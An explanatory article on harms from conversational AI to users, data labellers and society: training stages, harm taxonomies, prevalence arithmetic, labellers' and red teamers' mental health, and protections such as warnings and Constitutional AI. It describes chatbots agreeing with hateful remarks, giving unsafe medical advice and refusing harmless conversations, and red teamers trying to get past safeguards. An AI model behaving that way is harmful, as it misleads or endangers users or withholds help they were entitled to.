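# Harms from conversational AI to users, data labellers and society, and how to prevent them

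## How chatbots are made and whom they can harm

A conversational AI system, or chatbot, is software that converses with people in ordinary language. People use chatbots to look things up, draft letters and write computer code, and some use them for company. The best known is ChatGPT, which the San Francisco company OpenAI launched in November 2022. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

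In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot that searched a user's message for certain patterns and turned the user's words into a reply. Someone who typed "I am unhappy" might get back a question about being unhappy. The program had no representation of what unhappiness is, but its replies gave an illusion of understanding. Nearly all of today's chatbots instead run on a large language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text, and then train further to answer people.

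Chatbots can harm other people as well as their users. Companies pay labellers to write, rate or classify text for training and testing, or to provoke a model into producing it, and some of that text is disturbing. A chatbot can also affect people who never use one, for instance by repeating their private details or a slur against them. Who is at risk depends a good deal on the chatbot's stage of development.

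### From collected text to a released product

Developers begin by collecting text. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes chatbots whose makers gathered conversations from Twitter, the discussion site Reddit and film subtitles. In an end-to-end ("E2E") chatbot, one network turns the conversation so far into a reply, without hand-written rules. Training adjusts the network until it predicts such text well, including the abuse, stereotypes and personal details it contains. The people at risk at this stage are those who wrote the text, those who appear in it and members of the groups it insults, including many who will never use the chatbot.

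A network that only continues text is not very good at conversation, so developers train it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples. For some chatbots of that period, workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote friendly small talk under instructions to avoid offensive language. Dinan and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues (2020) instead had crowdworkers try to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, so that developers could train on the results.

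The next step is preference training. A labeller usually sees a question with two or more candidate answers and picks the best one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. When people do the rating, engineers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, but a language model can also replace some of the raters. This step exposes labellers to harm again, because a model needs examples of requests for violent or sexual material, and of good and bad answers to them, to learn to refuse such requests. It also puts users at risk, because the score reflects what raters approved of, and they can approve of an answer that does the user no good. Dinan and colleagues saw a related gap in how researchers evaluated the chatbots of 2021. The usual methods measured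 how human-like or engaging a conversation was, and none directly accounted for safety.

The company then writes instructions, usually hidden from the user, that come before the user's first message. They can give the chatbot a name, a tone, a personality and a list of subjects to avoid. A business that rents the model from its developer can generally add its own instructions, so the same model may serve as a homework tutor in one app and a romantic companion in another. The risk at this stage is mainly to users. Research cited by Dinan and colleagues found that people regard conversational agents as a different kind of partner from a website or a computer, partly because of their human-like design.

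Many companies run safety classifiers alongside the finished model. These are separate models that flag harmful or high-risk messages. A classifier may check the user's message, the chatbot's draft reply or both. If it flags either one, the system can send a prepared answer instead of the draft. Xu and colleagues compared this arrangement with several others, including cleaning the training text and blocking listed words, and found that it worked best.

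Classifiers can miss unsafe messages and flag harmless ones. Dinan and colleagues ran three tools on 500 messages written by people and chatbots. A list of offensive words found only 7% of the unsafe messages, though about 94% of its flags were correct. A trained classifier found 49%, but 30% of its flags were wrong. In a separate test, it flagged a remark about preferring whiskey to wine. These figures are five years old and a poor guide to current products, but a more sensitive classifier still misses fewer unsafe messages and interrupts more harmless ones. To train a classifier, people also have to read and label examples of what it is meant to catch.

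Dinan and colleagues proposed eight matters for researchers to think through before releasing a chatbot to the public, from its intended use to a way for users to report problems. Once released, a chatbot can harm people who took no part in the conversation. For example, a user may publish a false story that the chatbot helped to write, or act on its bad advice about somebody else's medicine.

### Harm, hazard and scale

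A harm is a setback to someone's health, interests or rights. The philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out that the usual legal sense of the word is narrower than the ordinary one, because it requires that somebody, possibly the person harmed, invade an interest. An earthquake therefore harms people only in the ordinary sense. The ordinary sense is the better starting point for chatbots, because a man who takes a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice is worse off whether or not a court would find anyone negligent.

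"Setback" also implies a comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared. Suppose a woman grows lonelier over six months of talking to a chatbot every night. The chatbot harmed her only if she would have been less lonely without it, and no one can observe what would have happened. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from that missing comparison.

A hazard is something that could lead to harm but may not. *Name it to tame it*, by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), similarly defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an "AI incident". An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. A single harmful output is a hazard in this sense, because the user may ignore it, check it or dismiss it.

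An exchange from a 2018 study by Bickmore and colleagues, which Dinan and colleagues reproduce, shows the difference between a serious hazard and a recorded injury. A participant told Siri, Apple's voice assistant, about taking the opioid OxyContin for back pain and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the participant concluded that drinking was safe until then. The researchers rated the potential harm as death, but no injury was recorded in the exchange, which took place in a study session with a research assistant present.

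How often do hazards become harms? For most kinds nobody has a firm figure, but even a very low rate matters in a product of this size. Take a harm that befalls 1 in 100,000 users in a given week. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. Then:

900,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 9,000 people a week.

At 1.2 billion users, the number is 12,000. The rate is an illustration, not a measurement, and the 9,000 people harmed each week may be the same people or new ones. If they are new each week, the total for a year would be 468,000. A developer could run tens of thousands of test conversations and never see the failure.

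By the same arithmetic, prevention can disrupt many harmless conversations. Even a classifier that recognised all 9,000 people and wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 of everyone else would interrupt about 900,000 other users a week, a hundred for each person it was meant to protect. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* lists learning, writing, planning and building among the things people do with ChatGPT. Although OpenAI is describing its own product, the benefits are real enough that users lose something when a chatbot refuses or cuts off a harmless conversation, and a refusal can do harm if the user needed the answer. Dinan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a companion chatbot that comforts millions of people and harms a handful. Someone who adds up benefits and losses may accept that trade-off, but it may be unacceptable to those who start from the rights of the handful.

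### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Most of what the public hears about harm from chatbots comes from case reports, which are accounts of what happened to one person from a doctor, a family, a journalist or a court filing. A good case report can show that a harm is possible and in what order things happened, but not how common the harm is. It also rarely establishes whether the person would have been harmed without the chatbot.

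Chat logs give more detail, since they preserve what the user and the chatbot wrote, but they don't show what the user did outside the chat. A log may end with a user announcing a plan to stop taking medication, with no record of whether they did. People who share their logs because something went wrong are also not representative of ordinary users, and the companies hold the complete records.

Surveys cover ordinary users and their lives outside the chat, but they are weak evidence of what causes what. If heavy users report more loneliness, the chatbot may have made them lonely, lonely people may have sought out the chatbot, or both.

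Researchers can deal with that problem by running a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who uses which chatbot, or none. If the groups are large enough and differ afterwards, the assignment is the likely cause. This is the strongest design for studying common, moderate effects such as a shift in opinion or mood, but it is nearly useless for rare, severe harms. If a harm affects 1 user in 100,000 each week, a one-week experiment on 3,000 people has about a 97% chance of recording no cases. For a 95% chance of seeing even one, researchers would need about 300,000 participants. They also cannot ethically assign a person in crisis to a chatbot they expect to make things worse.

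In a simulation, a researcher or another language model plays the user. Nobody is at risk, so the invented user can be suicidal or deluded, and researchers can run the test thousands of times. The test measures hazard, meaning how often the chatbot gives that character a dangerous reply. Researchers need other evidence to tell whether a real person would have written the same messages or acted on the reply.

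### Two early classifications

In 2021, Dinan and colleagues sorted the safety problems of chatbots into three types. One is the "Instigator" effect, in which the chatbot itself produces harmful content. They also call it the Tay effect, after a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 for offensive language. What counts as harmful can depend on the audience. In one of their examples, a chatbot read out a news article saying that Santa Claus was dead, which is a problem only if a child is listening.

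The "Yea-sayer" effect, named after ELIZA, occurs when a system agrees with something harmful the user says, or otherwise responds badly to it. The "Impostor" effect occurs when a system gives unsafe advice when safety is at stake, such as in response to a medical question, a fire or a user's talk of self-harm. The Siri exchange is an example of the Impostor effect.

A list of offensive words could catch much of what Tay wrote, because the sentences were vile in themselves. But a reply like "I agree with you!" becomes harmful when it answers a hateful remark, and a reader who saw only the reply couldn't tell. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Recent Advances towards Safe, Responsible, and Moral Dialogue Systems*, describe a user who applauds a man for using violence and a chatbot that replies that it agrees and would like to see this happen. They also cite a finding by Baheti and colleagues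 that chatbots were three times more likely to agree with toxic statements than with safe ones. Whether advice is safe also depends on the dialogue, since setting an alarm for ten is harmless unless the user has just mentioned opioids and alcohol.

Cleaner training text can reduce the abuse that a chatbot produces unprompted, but it does not make the chatbot understand the user's situation. Dinan and colleagues point to an experiment in which a model trained on filtered text was less offensive but still responded inappropriately to abusive users. For dangerous situations, they favoured detecting the user's need and sending an answer written by experts, or consulting a human expert. Current models follow a conversation far better than the ones they tested, so their examples are more dated than the distinction between these failures. Their scheme classifies replies, so it misses harms that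 do not come from any single bad reply. Dinan and colleagues worried that a companion chatbot might displace human company and create an unhealthy reliance, but they left users' relationships with chatbots outside their three types.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, cast a wider net. The authors, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, listed 21 risks in six areas:

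- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- leaks of private or sensitive information, and correct guesses at it
- false or misleading information
- malicious uses, such as fraud and disinformation
- harms from conversation itself, as when a human-like manner leads users to trust a system too far
- effects on jobs, creative work, access to the technology and the environment

Many of the people on this list are not users. Someone can fall victim to a personalised scam, or lose commissions as an illustrator, without ever having spoken to a chatbot. Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated" and illustrated it with an invented dialogue, so the list is useful for deciding which harms to look for, but it doesn't measure how often they occur.

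Neither scheme covers labellers. Weidinger and colleagues consider only the risks of operating a language model and explicitly set aside those of training one, including the working conditions of the people who annotate the data. Dinan and colleagues often mention crowdworkers, who write small talk, provoke chatbots and judge whether a reply would be acceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger. They mention the workers' own experience only in passing, as something that researchers who run human tests must fund and monitor. The OECD definition is broader on this point. It covers harm from the development of an AI system as well as from its use, and includes breaches of labour rights alongside injuries to health. A labeller who falls ill from the work can therefore be the victim of an AI incident before anyone uses the chatbot.

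## How labelling work harms the people who do it

Much labelling is dull. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker in India whose task was to check and compare two answers. The same task becomes disturbing when the question is about torture or child abuse, because the labeller has to read both answers closely enough to choose between them. Other labellers help train safety classifiers by sorting passages into categories such as threats, hate speech and sexual violence. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that people have to sort and annotate thousands of examples before a model can write an autopsy report.

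Some labellers write harmful requests themselves, so that a chatbot can learn to refuse them. Red teamers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), they may have to play a harasser or a sex trafficker, plan how to get past the safeguards, and then judge how harmful the reply is. Red teamers also play users at risk, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice.

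Job titles are a poor guide to the work people do. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI systems, and 25 of them did more than one of these tasks.

### Reading disturbing material

In the best-known case, TIME magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya at the outsourcing company Sama had labelled passages about sexual abuse, murder and torture for OpenAI, which wanted a tool to detect such text. They took home less than $2 an hour. One man told the magazine that he had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. Sama said that its workers could see trained therapists. The man's account suggests that text alone can trouble a reader long afterwards, but it does not show how many labellers are affected.

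Researchers know more about content moderators, who review what users post on platforms. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, studied two samples of workers, with funding from Microsoft. In the larger sample, 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines filled in questionnaires. The smaller sample, in the Seattle area, had 19 moderators and a comparison group of 26 workers in technical support or data labelling. Trained interviewers also assessed the Seattle workers for psychiatric disorders, and saw them again three months later.

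The questionnaires covered depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which people relive a frightening event and avoid reminders of it.

| | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison workers (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | no interviews | 1 person | none |
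| Current mood disorder, by interview | no interviews | 3 people | none |
| Past major depression, by interview | no interviews | 11 people | 7 people |

The moderators' questionnaire rates are far above those in general populations, where Gauthier and colleagues put PTSD at no more than 8.4% over a year and depression at no more than 10.4%. But questionnaires only screen for illness. Five of the 19 US moderators scored above the cut-off for PTSD, while interviewers found current PTSD in one. The US moderators' questionnaire rates of probable PTSD and depression also did not differ significantly from the comparison workers' rates.

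The interviews point to more depression among moderators. Gauthier and colleagues calculate that the US moderators were about eight times as likely as the comparison workers to have a current mood disorder, but only three moderators and none of the comparison workers had one. Some of the past episodes of depression may also have come before the job. After three months, the two groups no longer differed on depression. More of the comparison workers reported hazardous drinking (38.5%, against 10.5% of the moderators).

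Other surveys of moderators also found a great deal of distress. Gauthier and colleagues report that Spence and colleagues (2024) found a clinical level of general distress in 53% of 167 moderators. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that Spence and colleagues found moderate to severe distress in 93.1% of 188 moderators. Neither figure is a rate of diagnosed illness, and the two may differ because of the samples or the thresholds used for distress.

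### Hours of exposure and other predictors

Gauthier and colleagues found no clear relationship in either sample between moderators' symptoms and the hours they spent on disturbing material each day. However, most of the moderators spent around four hours a day or less on such material, perhaps because employers capped it. With so little variation in hours, the study could easily have missed an effect, and it cannot show what eight hours a day would do.

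Spence and colleagues, however, found more distress among moderators with more exposure. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 workers, 30 of whom spent more than four hours at a stretch on content. Workers with longer hours tended to report worse sleep. The correlation was 0.36 for weekly hours and 0.43 for unbroken hours in a day, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even so, workers on average rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare.

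In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, the strongest predictor of symptoms was how often people had negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser", which also predicted PTSD and depression scores three months later. Because thinking badly of oneself is part of being depressed, these findings are less informative than they look. Stress and avoidant coping, such as drinking to avoid a feeling, were also associated with worse symptoms, though not on every measure in both samples.

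Gauthier and colleagues conclude that how the work is organised affects the risk, but their evidence is rather weak. Moderators who thought poorly of their workplace's culture were more depressed in both samples, but depression may also make people judge a workplace more harshly. None of the workplace measures predicted symptoms three months later.

Nobody assessed the moderators before they started the job, so the study also cannot rule out that people already prone to depression were more likely to take it. The researchers recruited only current moderators, so the figures understate the harm if the people the job hurts most tend to leave.

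### From moderators to labellers

The percentages for moderators do not apply to people who label text for chatbots. Around nine in ten of the moderators in both samples dealt with pornographic or explicit material, often as images or video. About two-thirds of the international moderators and nine in ten of the US ones dealt with child abuse. The results for the comparison workers are also weak evidence of how classifying descriptions of rape affects labellers. Some of these workers were data labellers, but Gauthier and colleagues chose people who did not expect to see anything distressing.

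Labellers, like moderators, could develop PTSD from their work. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual accepts repeated exposure to the details of traumatic events as a possible cause, even through electronic media, if the exposure is part of someone's work.

*Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies* (Al Emadi and Zaghouani, 2024) argues that labelling hate speech may be harder on people than moderating it, because labellers must study each item carefully to choose among several labels. This is plausible, but the paper reviews earlier literature. Al Emadi and Zaghouani found no research on how the work affects labellers, and they could not interview any because they did not have ethics approval.

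### Writing harm and acting it out

Unlike moderators, who judge what other people have made, red teamers have to think up the material themselves, and they do their job well when the chatbot produces something vile. Gillespie and colleagues quote one red teamer's motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees read white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers used language, then shared this with the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves for doing it.

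Psychologists use the term moral injury for the guilt and shame people can feel after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Pendse and colleagues argue that red teamers are at risk of it because they actively help produce the harm. They cite studies in which American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after the researchers controlled for exposure to violence.

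Typing threats to a chatbot may be stressful for red teamers even though they know it hurts nobody. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment by Slater and colleagues, who asked people to give electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. The participants knew that she was not real, but their bodies still showed signs of stress. The reaction was weaker, though still measurable, when they communicated with her only through text. This supports the idea that people can react to a simulated victim, but it doesn't establish that the stress lasts. War is also a very distant comparison for an office job.

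An interview from the *AURA* study supports this more directly. A red teamer who worked from a prepared list of harmful prompts found it reassuring to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". This suggests that writing harmful prompts can add to the harm done by the content itself.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 red teamers who had faced prejudice in South Korea for attending universities outside Seoul. They spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini produce demeaning statements about people like themselves. Measurements before and after the session showed a sharp rise in distress. The average increase was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which statisticians count as a large effect. Participants also believed afterwards that others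 saw their group less favourably, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

The study had no control group doing an equally demanding but harmless task, so hard work and frustration may have caused part of the distress. The researchers had also screened out seven applicants with signs of possible trauma, who might have fared worse. However, no participant reported lasting distress, 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and interviews suggested that many felt empowered by protecting others from biased systems. Pendse and colleagues note that red teamers in a study by the AI company Anthropic also felt positive about their tasks. People may experience a short session they choose to attend very differently from months of such work for a wage.

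### Warnings, refusals and pay

Warnings are of limited use to labellers who cannot afford to turn the work down, and some labellers get no clear warning. A researcher at the Aapti Institute told the Indian outlet BehanBox that online advertisements in India promise easy money for part-time work without making clear what the job is, how long it takes or who the client is. Another BehanBox article says the promise of flexible work from home draws young people and educated women into low-paid data work. It reports that vendors compete by cutting labour costs, and that generative AI has often brought workers more extreme and violent material.

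Labellers in richer countries describe similar pressures. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States. The survey covered chatbot raters and red teamers, but also people who rate search results. Seventy percent said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. The right to opt out can also be of little use in practice. A worker who had seen videos of people dying said refusing such tasks might mean having no tasks at all.

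Vendors often add to the pressure by using automated systems to flag workers who miss speed or quality targets, and 31% of respondents had been suspended, most of them without pay. One former worker for Outlier, a platform belonging to the data company Scale AI, described a red-teaming task that paid nothing unless workers made the chatbot misbehave within two hours. Under that rule, a red teamer who stops early because the material is upsetting goes unpaid for the time already worked.

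Median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, but only 30% of respondents received pay for time spent waiting for tasks. Someone with that wage and those hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns:

(29 × $15) ÷ 37 = about $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study in which workers in poorer countries were unpaid for 7.8 of the 22.7 hours they spent each week on a labelling platform, or about 34%.

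Insecure pay can harm labellers who never see anything disturbing, and hiding the worst text would not prevent this harm. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, said that workers left their computers on overnight and started at three in the morning when a good job appeared. A Kenyan labeller named Kanyugi told the news agency AFP about workers who had bad backs, failing eyesight, anxiety and depression after extremely long hours.

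AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited survey respondents through social media and worker networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for American data workers in general. The union also has an interest in the result. The survey is better evidence that practices such as unpaid suspensions exist than of how common they are.

AFP reported in October 2025 that workers had filed several US lawsuits against Scale AI, alleging that it failed to pay them, classified employees as contractors, or exposed them to traumatising content without adequate safeguards. Scale AI has disputed such claims, saying that it warns workers about sensitive content and lets them opt out. The survey is relevant to this defence but doesn't settle it, because workers with a formal right to refuse a task may still be unable to afford to refuse it.

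### Secrecy and isolation

Many labellers and red teamers sign non-disclosure agreements, which limit what they may say about their work. This could affect their health. Among the international moderators whom Gauthier and colleagues studied, those who had talked about their job with fewer people had more symptoms of PTSD and depression. However, the symptoms may have led them to withdraw, and the US sample showed no clear link. According to Gillespie and colleagues, red teamers may also keep quiet because they don't want to expose the people they love to what they have seen.

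Secrecy can also make it harder for workers to leave for another job. One American worker said that she could not describe her experience on a résumé. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* reports that the Data Labelers Association in Kenya is campaigning for an end to strict secrecy agreements, better pay and mental health care.

Secrecy also keeps researchers from learning how common the injuries are. Zhang and colleagues protected participants' anonymity by not asking who employed them, and so could not compare employers. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in six countries investigated their own workplaces with colleagues. Such accounts can reveal practices that an outsider would miss, but they are not a representative sample. Employers' records can also mislead. Gillespie and colleagues describe a public red-teaming event where nobody used the on-call therapists, which the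 organisers took as a sign of safety. But people may also avoid therapists because of stigma, or because they do not realise they need one.

### Why people want the work

The American survey also shows why many labellers would rather improve the job than lose it. A third of respondents had a disability, and several interviewees said that illness or caring for a child ruled out a conventional workplace. Others valued choosing their own hours, the friends they had made online, or the skill of judging an answer well. One worker, a former victims' advocate, had always volunteered for sensitive tasks because she knew how to deal with them. She said someone had to train the bot, though some subjects still made her lose faith in humanity.

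## Protecting labellers: warnings, exposure limits and automated labelling

A labeller's risk depends partly on the person who sets up the task, who decides what workers will read, how the advertisement describes it and what happens to someone who quits halfway. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, call these people task designers and interviewed 23 of them, 16 in industry and seven in universities, all but one in the United States. Researchers have tested few protections on labellers themselves. Most experiments used content moderators, or ordinary people doing a moderator's job for half an hour, and several common protections made no measurable difference.

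### Deciding what to collect

The surest way to protect labellers is to avoid collecting labels that require them to read upsetting passages. A task designer can reuse an existing dataset, or ask three people to label each item instead of five, which cuts the number of views by 40%. However, using fewer labellers can lose useful information about where they disagree.

If the data are necessary, the designer has to judge how much workers can stand. Most of the interviewees guessed. One assumed that crowdworkers were used to such material and were "not getting new revelations about how the internet works". Another reviewed the items with colleagues to agree on a threshold, and a third considered the proportion of negative items. Qian and colleagues found that the designers relied on their own intuitions rather than using shared standards or asking workers.

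Some designers learned of the harm only from complaints. One worker told a designer that the content had given him PTSD. Another designer had stopped collecting feedback because they believed workers would exaggerate. On one platform, workers who left a task early never saw the feedback form, so designers were least likely to hear from the people the task had upset most.

### Warnings and consent

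The interviewees also disagreed about what counts as a warning. Some thought an accurate description of the task was enough. One added keywords such as "toxicity", and another mentioned "sensitive or controversial material" without saying what it was. Others said that the task contained hate speech, or that it might cause fear and depression.

Few of them had rules to follow. One company had a department that checked every task before launch, but a designer elsewhere said ignoring the guidelines there would have no consequences. University ethics boards had exempted all the academics' projects from the stricter rules for research on people.

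Many designers also feared that warnings would spoil the data, either by putting off too many workers or by making those who stayed see harm because they expected it. One academic, who studied bias in job advertisements, worried that too much detail would shape the answers. But another designer got more answers that were short and vague after failing to warn workers properly, and several thought that prepared workers did better work. These are impressions, which a designer could easily test by warning a random half of the workers in detail and comparing the labels.

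Warnings may do little to make disturbing material less upsetting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled the experiments on content warnings and found no effect on people's emotional response to the material. According to a summary by Life in Mind, an Australian suicide-prevention website, warnings also had no meaningful effect on whether people avoided the material, and they increased distress beforehand. This research concerns warnings in general, not paid labelling. Labellers still need warnings, mainly so they can decide whether to take the job.

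For *Worker Discretion Advised* (September 2025), Qian, Suh and colleagues held hour-long design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three representatives of crowdsourcing platforms. They met each person separately, partly so that workers could speak freely. Participants discussed mock-ups of warnings, which ranged from a general label to examples with a severity scale, and mock-ups of filters that would hide certain tasks from a worker.

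Some workers wanted filters to block particular kinds of content, while others preferred to decide task by task because a filter might leave them with less work. One worker said that a platform should stop showing sensitive tasks to anyone who had declined them. A platform representative was more sceptical, saying that such a setting "gives the company or the employer some cover".

A filter also needs an agreed definition of "sensitive", and the designers did not have one. One designer took it to mean private information about workers, while another thought of the viewer warnings on Netflix. Workers also don't always know their limits in advance. One saw a violent fight in a task and only then realised that they never wanted to see people getting injured. A platform executive suggested telling workers the odds of seeing a given kind of content, such as 1 in 100. This would be more useful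 than a "may contain" warning, but a person or a model would have to sort the content first.

### The right to stop, and daily limits

Consent at the start is not enough, because labellers cannot know what later items will contain. One worker in the co-design study found part of a task distressing but felt there was "no option than to complete it". In the earlier interviews, a designer promised that quitting would not count against workers, but explained that those who quit would lose their pay.

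Several workers wanted at least part of the fee if they stopped early because of the content. One designer thought this reasonable, since unfinished work still contained usable data. Full pay would remove the financial reason to carry on, but someone could then collect the whole fee after a single item. Neither study measured whether letting workers stop without losing money reduces distress.

One worker earned $12.50 an hour for this kind of work, and several suggested $30 to $50. Some designers feared that higher pay would draw in people who would otherwise protect themselves. The platform executive proposed letting workers choose between a disturbing question and a larger number of harmless ones for the same money. That seems fairer than higher pay, but the platform would need enough harmless work to offer.

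The evidence on daily limits is only indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that longer hours were associated with worse sleep, but the larger study of moderators found no clear link between hours and symptoms. Neither study tested a cap. An employer could test one by randomly assigning labellers to two or four hours of disturbing material a day, with the same pay, and following them for several months.

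Breaks are a weaker limit on exposure, and production targets can undermine them. In *New Global Safety Standards Aim to Protect AI’s Most Traumatized Workers*, a report for TIME, Perrigo (2025) quotes Berfin Sirin Tunc, who moderates TikTok videos in Turkey for the outsourcing company Telus. She could take 150 minutes of "wellness breaks" a week, but kept thinking during them that she ought to get back to work. Telus said breaks were mandatory and totalled at least 90 minutes per eight-hour shift.

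### Blurring, greyscale and softened text

Facebook lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey. An early trial with working moderators gave some support to greyscale. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) had moderators review unaltered images for two weeks, then either grey or blurred ones for the next two. Those with grey images reported more positive feelings than before, while those with blurred images reported fewer and found the blur frustrating. Neither change reduced negative feelings. The moderators knew the images had changed, so they may have expected to feel better.

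Labellers may find images easier to work with when only part is blurred. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), partial blurring reduced reported negative feelings by about a quarter, and 103 of 107 participants could still interpret the picture. A filter that imitated a painting was less successful, as only 87 could describe the content and some compared the result to disturbing art.

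A more rigorous test found no benefit. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, randomly assigned 309 people to judge 32 images in original, grey or blurred form. The task raised anxiety and worsened mood by about the same amount in all three groups. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they had intrusive memories of the images during the next five minutes. Participants who saw blurred images said they tried hard to imagine the missing details, which may be why the blur did not help.

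In a second study, 365 people chose their own format, and 70% chose unaltered images. Those who chose grey or blurred ones fared no better. Because people picked their own group, this result is weaker evidence than the first. Both studies lasted about half an hour and few participants had ever worked as moderators, so the studies could have missed a benefit that builds up over months.

Most chatbot labellers work with text, which they cannot judge if it is blurred. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested rewording it instead. Their system hid the name of the group under attack and replaced insults with milder phrases, and some versions let moderators click to see the original. Eighty people in South Korea moderated 100 comments, some with the system and some without. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, but the system did not improve people's mood or reduce their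 fatigue. In interviews, participants still described it as a buffer that gave them time to prepare.

With 80 people in four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Participants who saw the softened comments rated them as less severe. This may not matter if labellers are deciding whether to remove a comment, but if they are scoring severity, softening the comments changes the scores.

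### Support afterwards

Some advice for people who handle graphic material is not supported by evidence. Guides for journalists suggest imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, tested this technique on 202 people and found no effect on anxiety, mood or unwanted memories. They also describe an experiment in which experienced moderators became more distressed after looking at pleasant pictures, such as baby animals, during breaks. A three-month resilience programme for moderators left burnout unchanged.

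Professional help has a better rationale, since treatments for PTSD exist, but crowdworkers rarely have access to it through their work. Workers do use it when it is easy to reach. For *Going PLACES* (2026), Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues recruited students in India, Ghana and Nigeria to provoke image generators into harmful output. At the university in Punjab, where the budget paid for a counsellor, about 39% of the students used the service. However, nobody used the on-call therapists at the public red-teaming event described earlier. The Punjab figure shows demand for counselling, but not how ill the students were or whether the counselling helped.

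Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) combined several protections when they built *PROSOCIALDIALOG*, an older dataset for teaching chatbots to object to harmful remarks instead of agreeing with them. They accepted only adult workers, warned them in advance and let them return anything that made them uncomfortable. They also pointed workers to a crisis line, answered feedback within 24 hours and paid about $15 an hour. The paper does not report whether these measures reduced distress.

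The team also had the language model GPT-3 draft the harmful side of each conversation, because asking workers to write it might hurt them. Workers still had to read it to write a constructive reply. They then supplied nearly half a million safety labels, with three people judging each of GPT-3's remarks.

### Replacing human labels with a model's

A model can also take over much of the reading. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described in 2022. They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and used it in two stages.

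In the first stage, a chatbot trained only to be helpful responds to a harmful request, often with a harmful answer. The researchers then show it one of the principles and ask it to criticise its answer and write a better one. They repeat this several times for each of many thousands of requests, then train a model on the revised answers.

In the second stage, preference training, the new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a language model instead of a human labeller picks the one that better fits a principle. Labellers therefore don't have to compare answers about subjects such as torture to produce the harmlessness labels. The researchers train the reward model on the language model's choices and on human choices about helpfulness.

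People still did some of the work. Human red teamers wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful requests that Bai and colleagues used, and a model wrote the rest. Crowdworkers also compared the finished chatbots.

Leading companies have since extended the approach. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to reason about written safety rules before answering. Another model, which could see the rules, scored the answers, so the method needed no human-written examples. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank answers. Neither account gives the share of harm labels that people still produce, but people clearly still do some of this work. The project by Rastogi and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected more than 26,000 examples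 of harmful images from students because existing tests missed local meanings. Some Nigerian students objected to a picture of a cat's eye because they associated cats with witchcraft.

### What automation leaves for people

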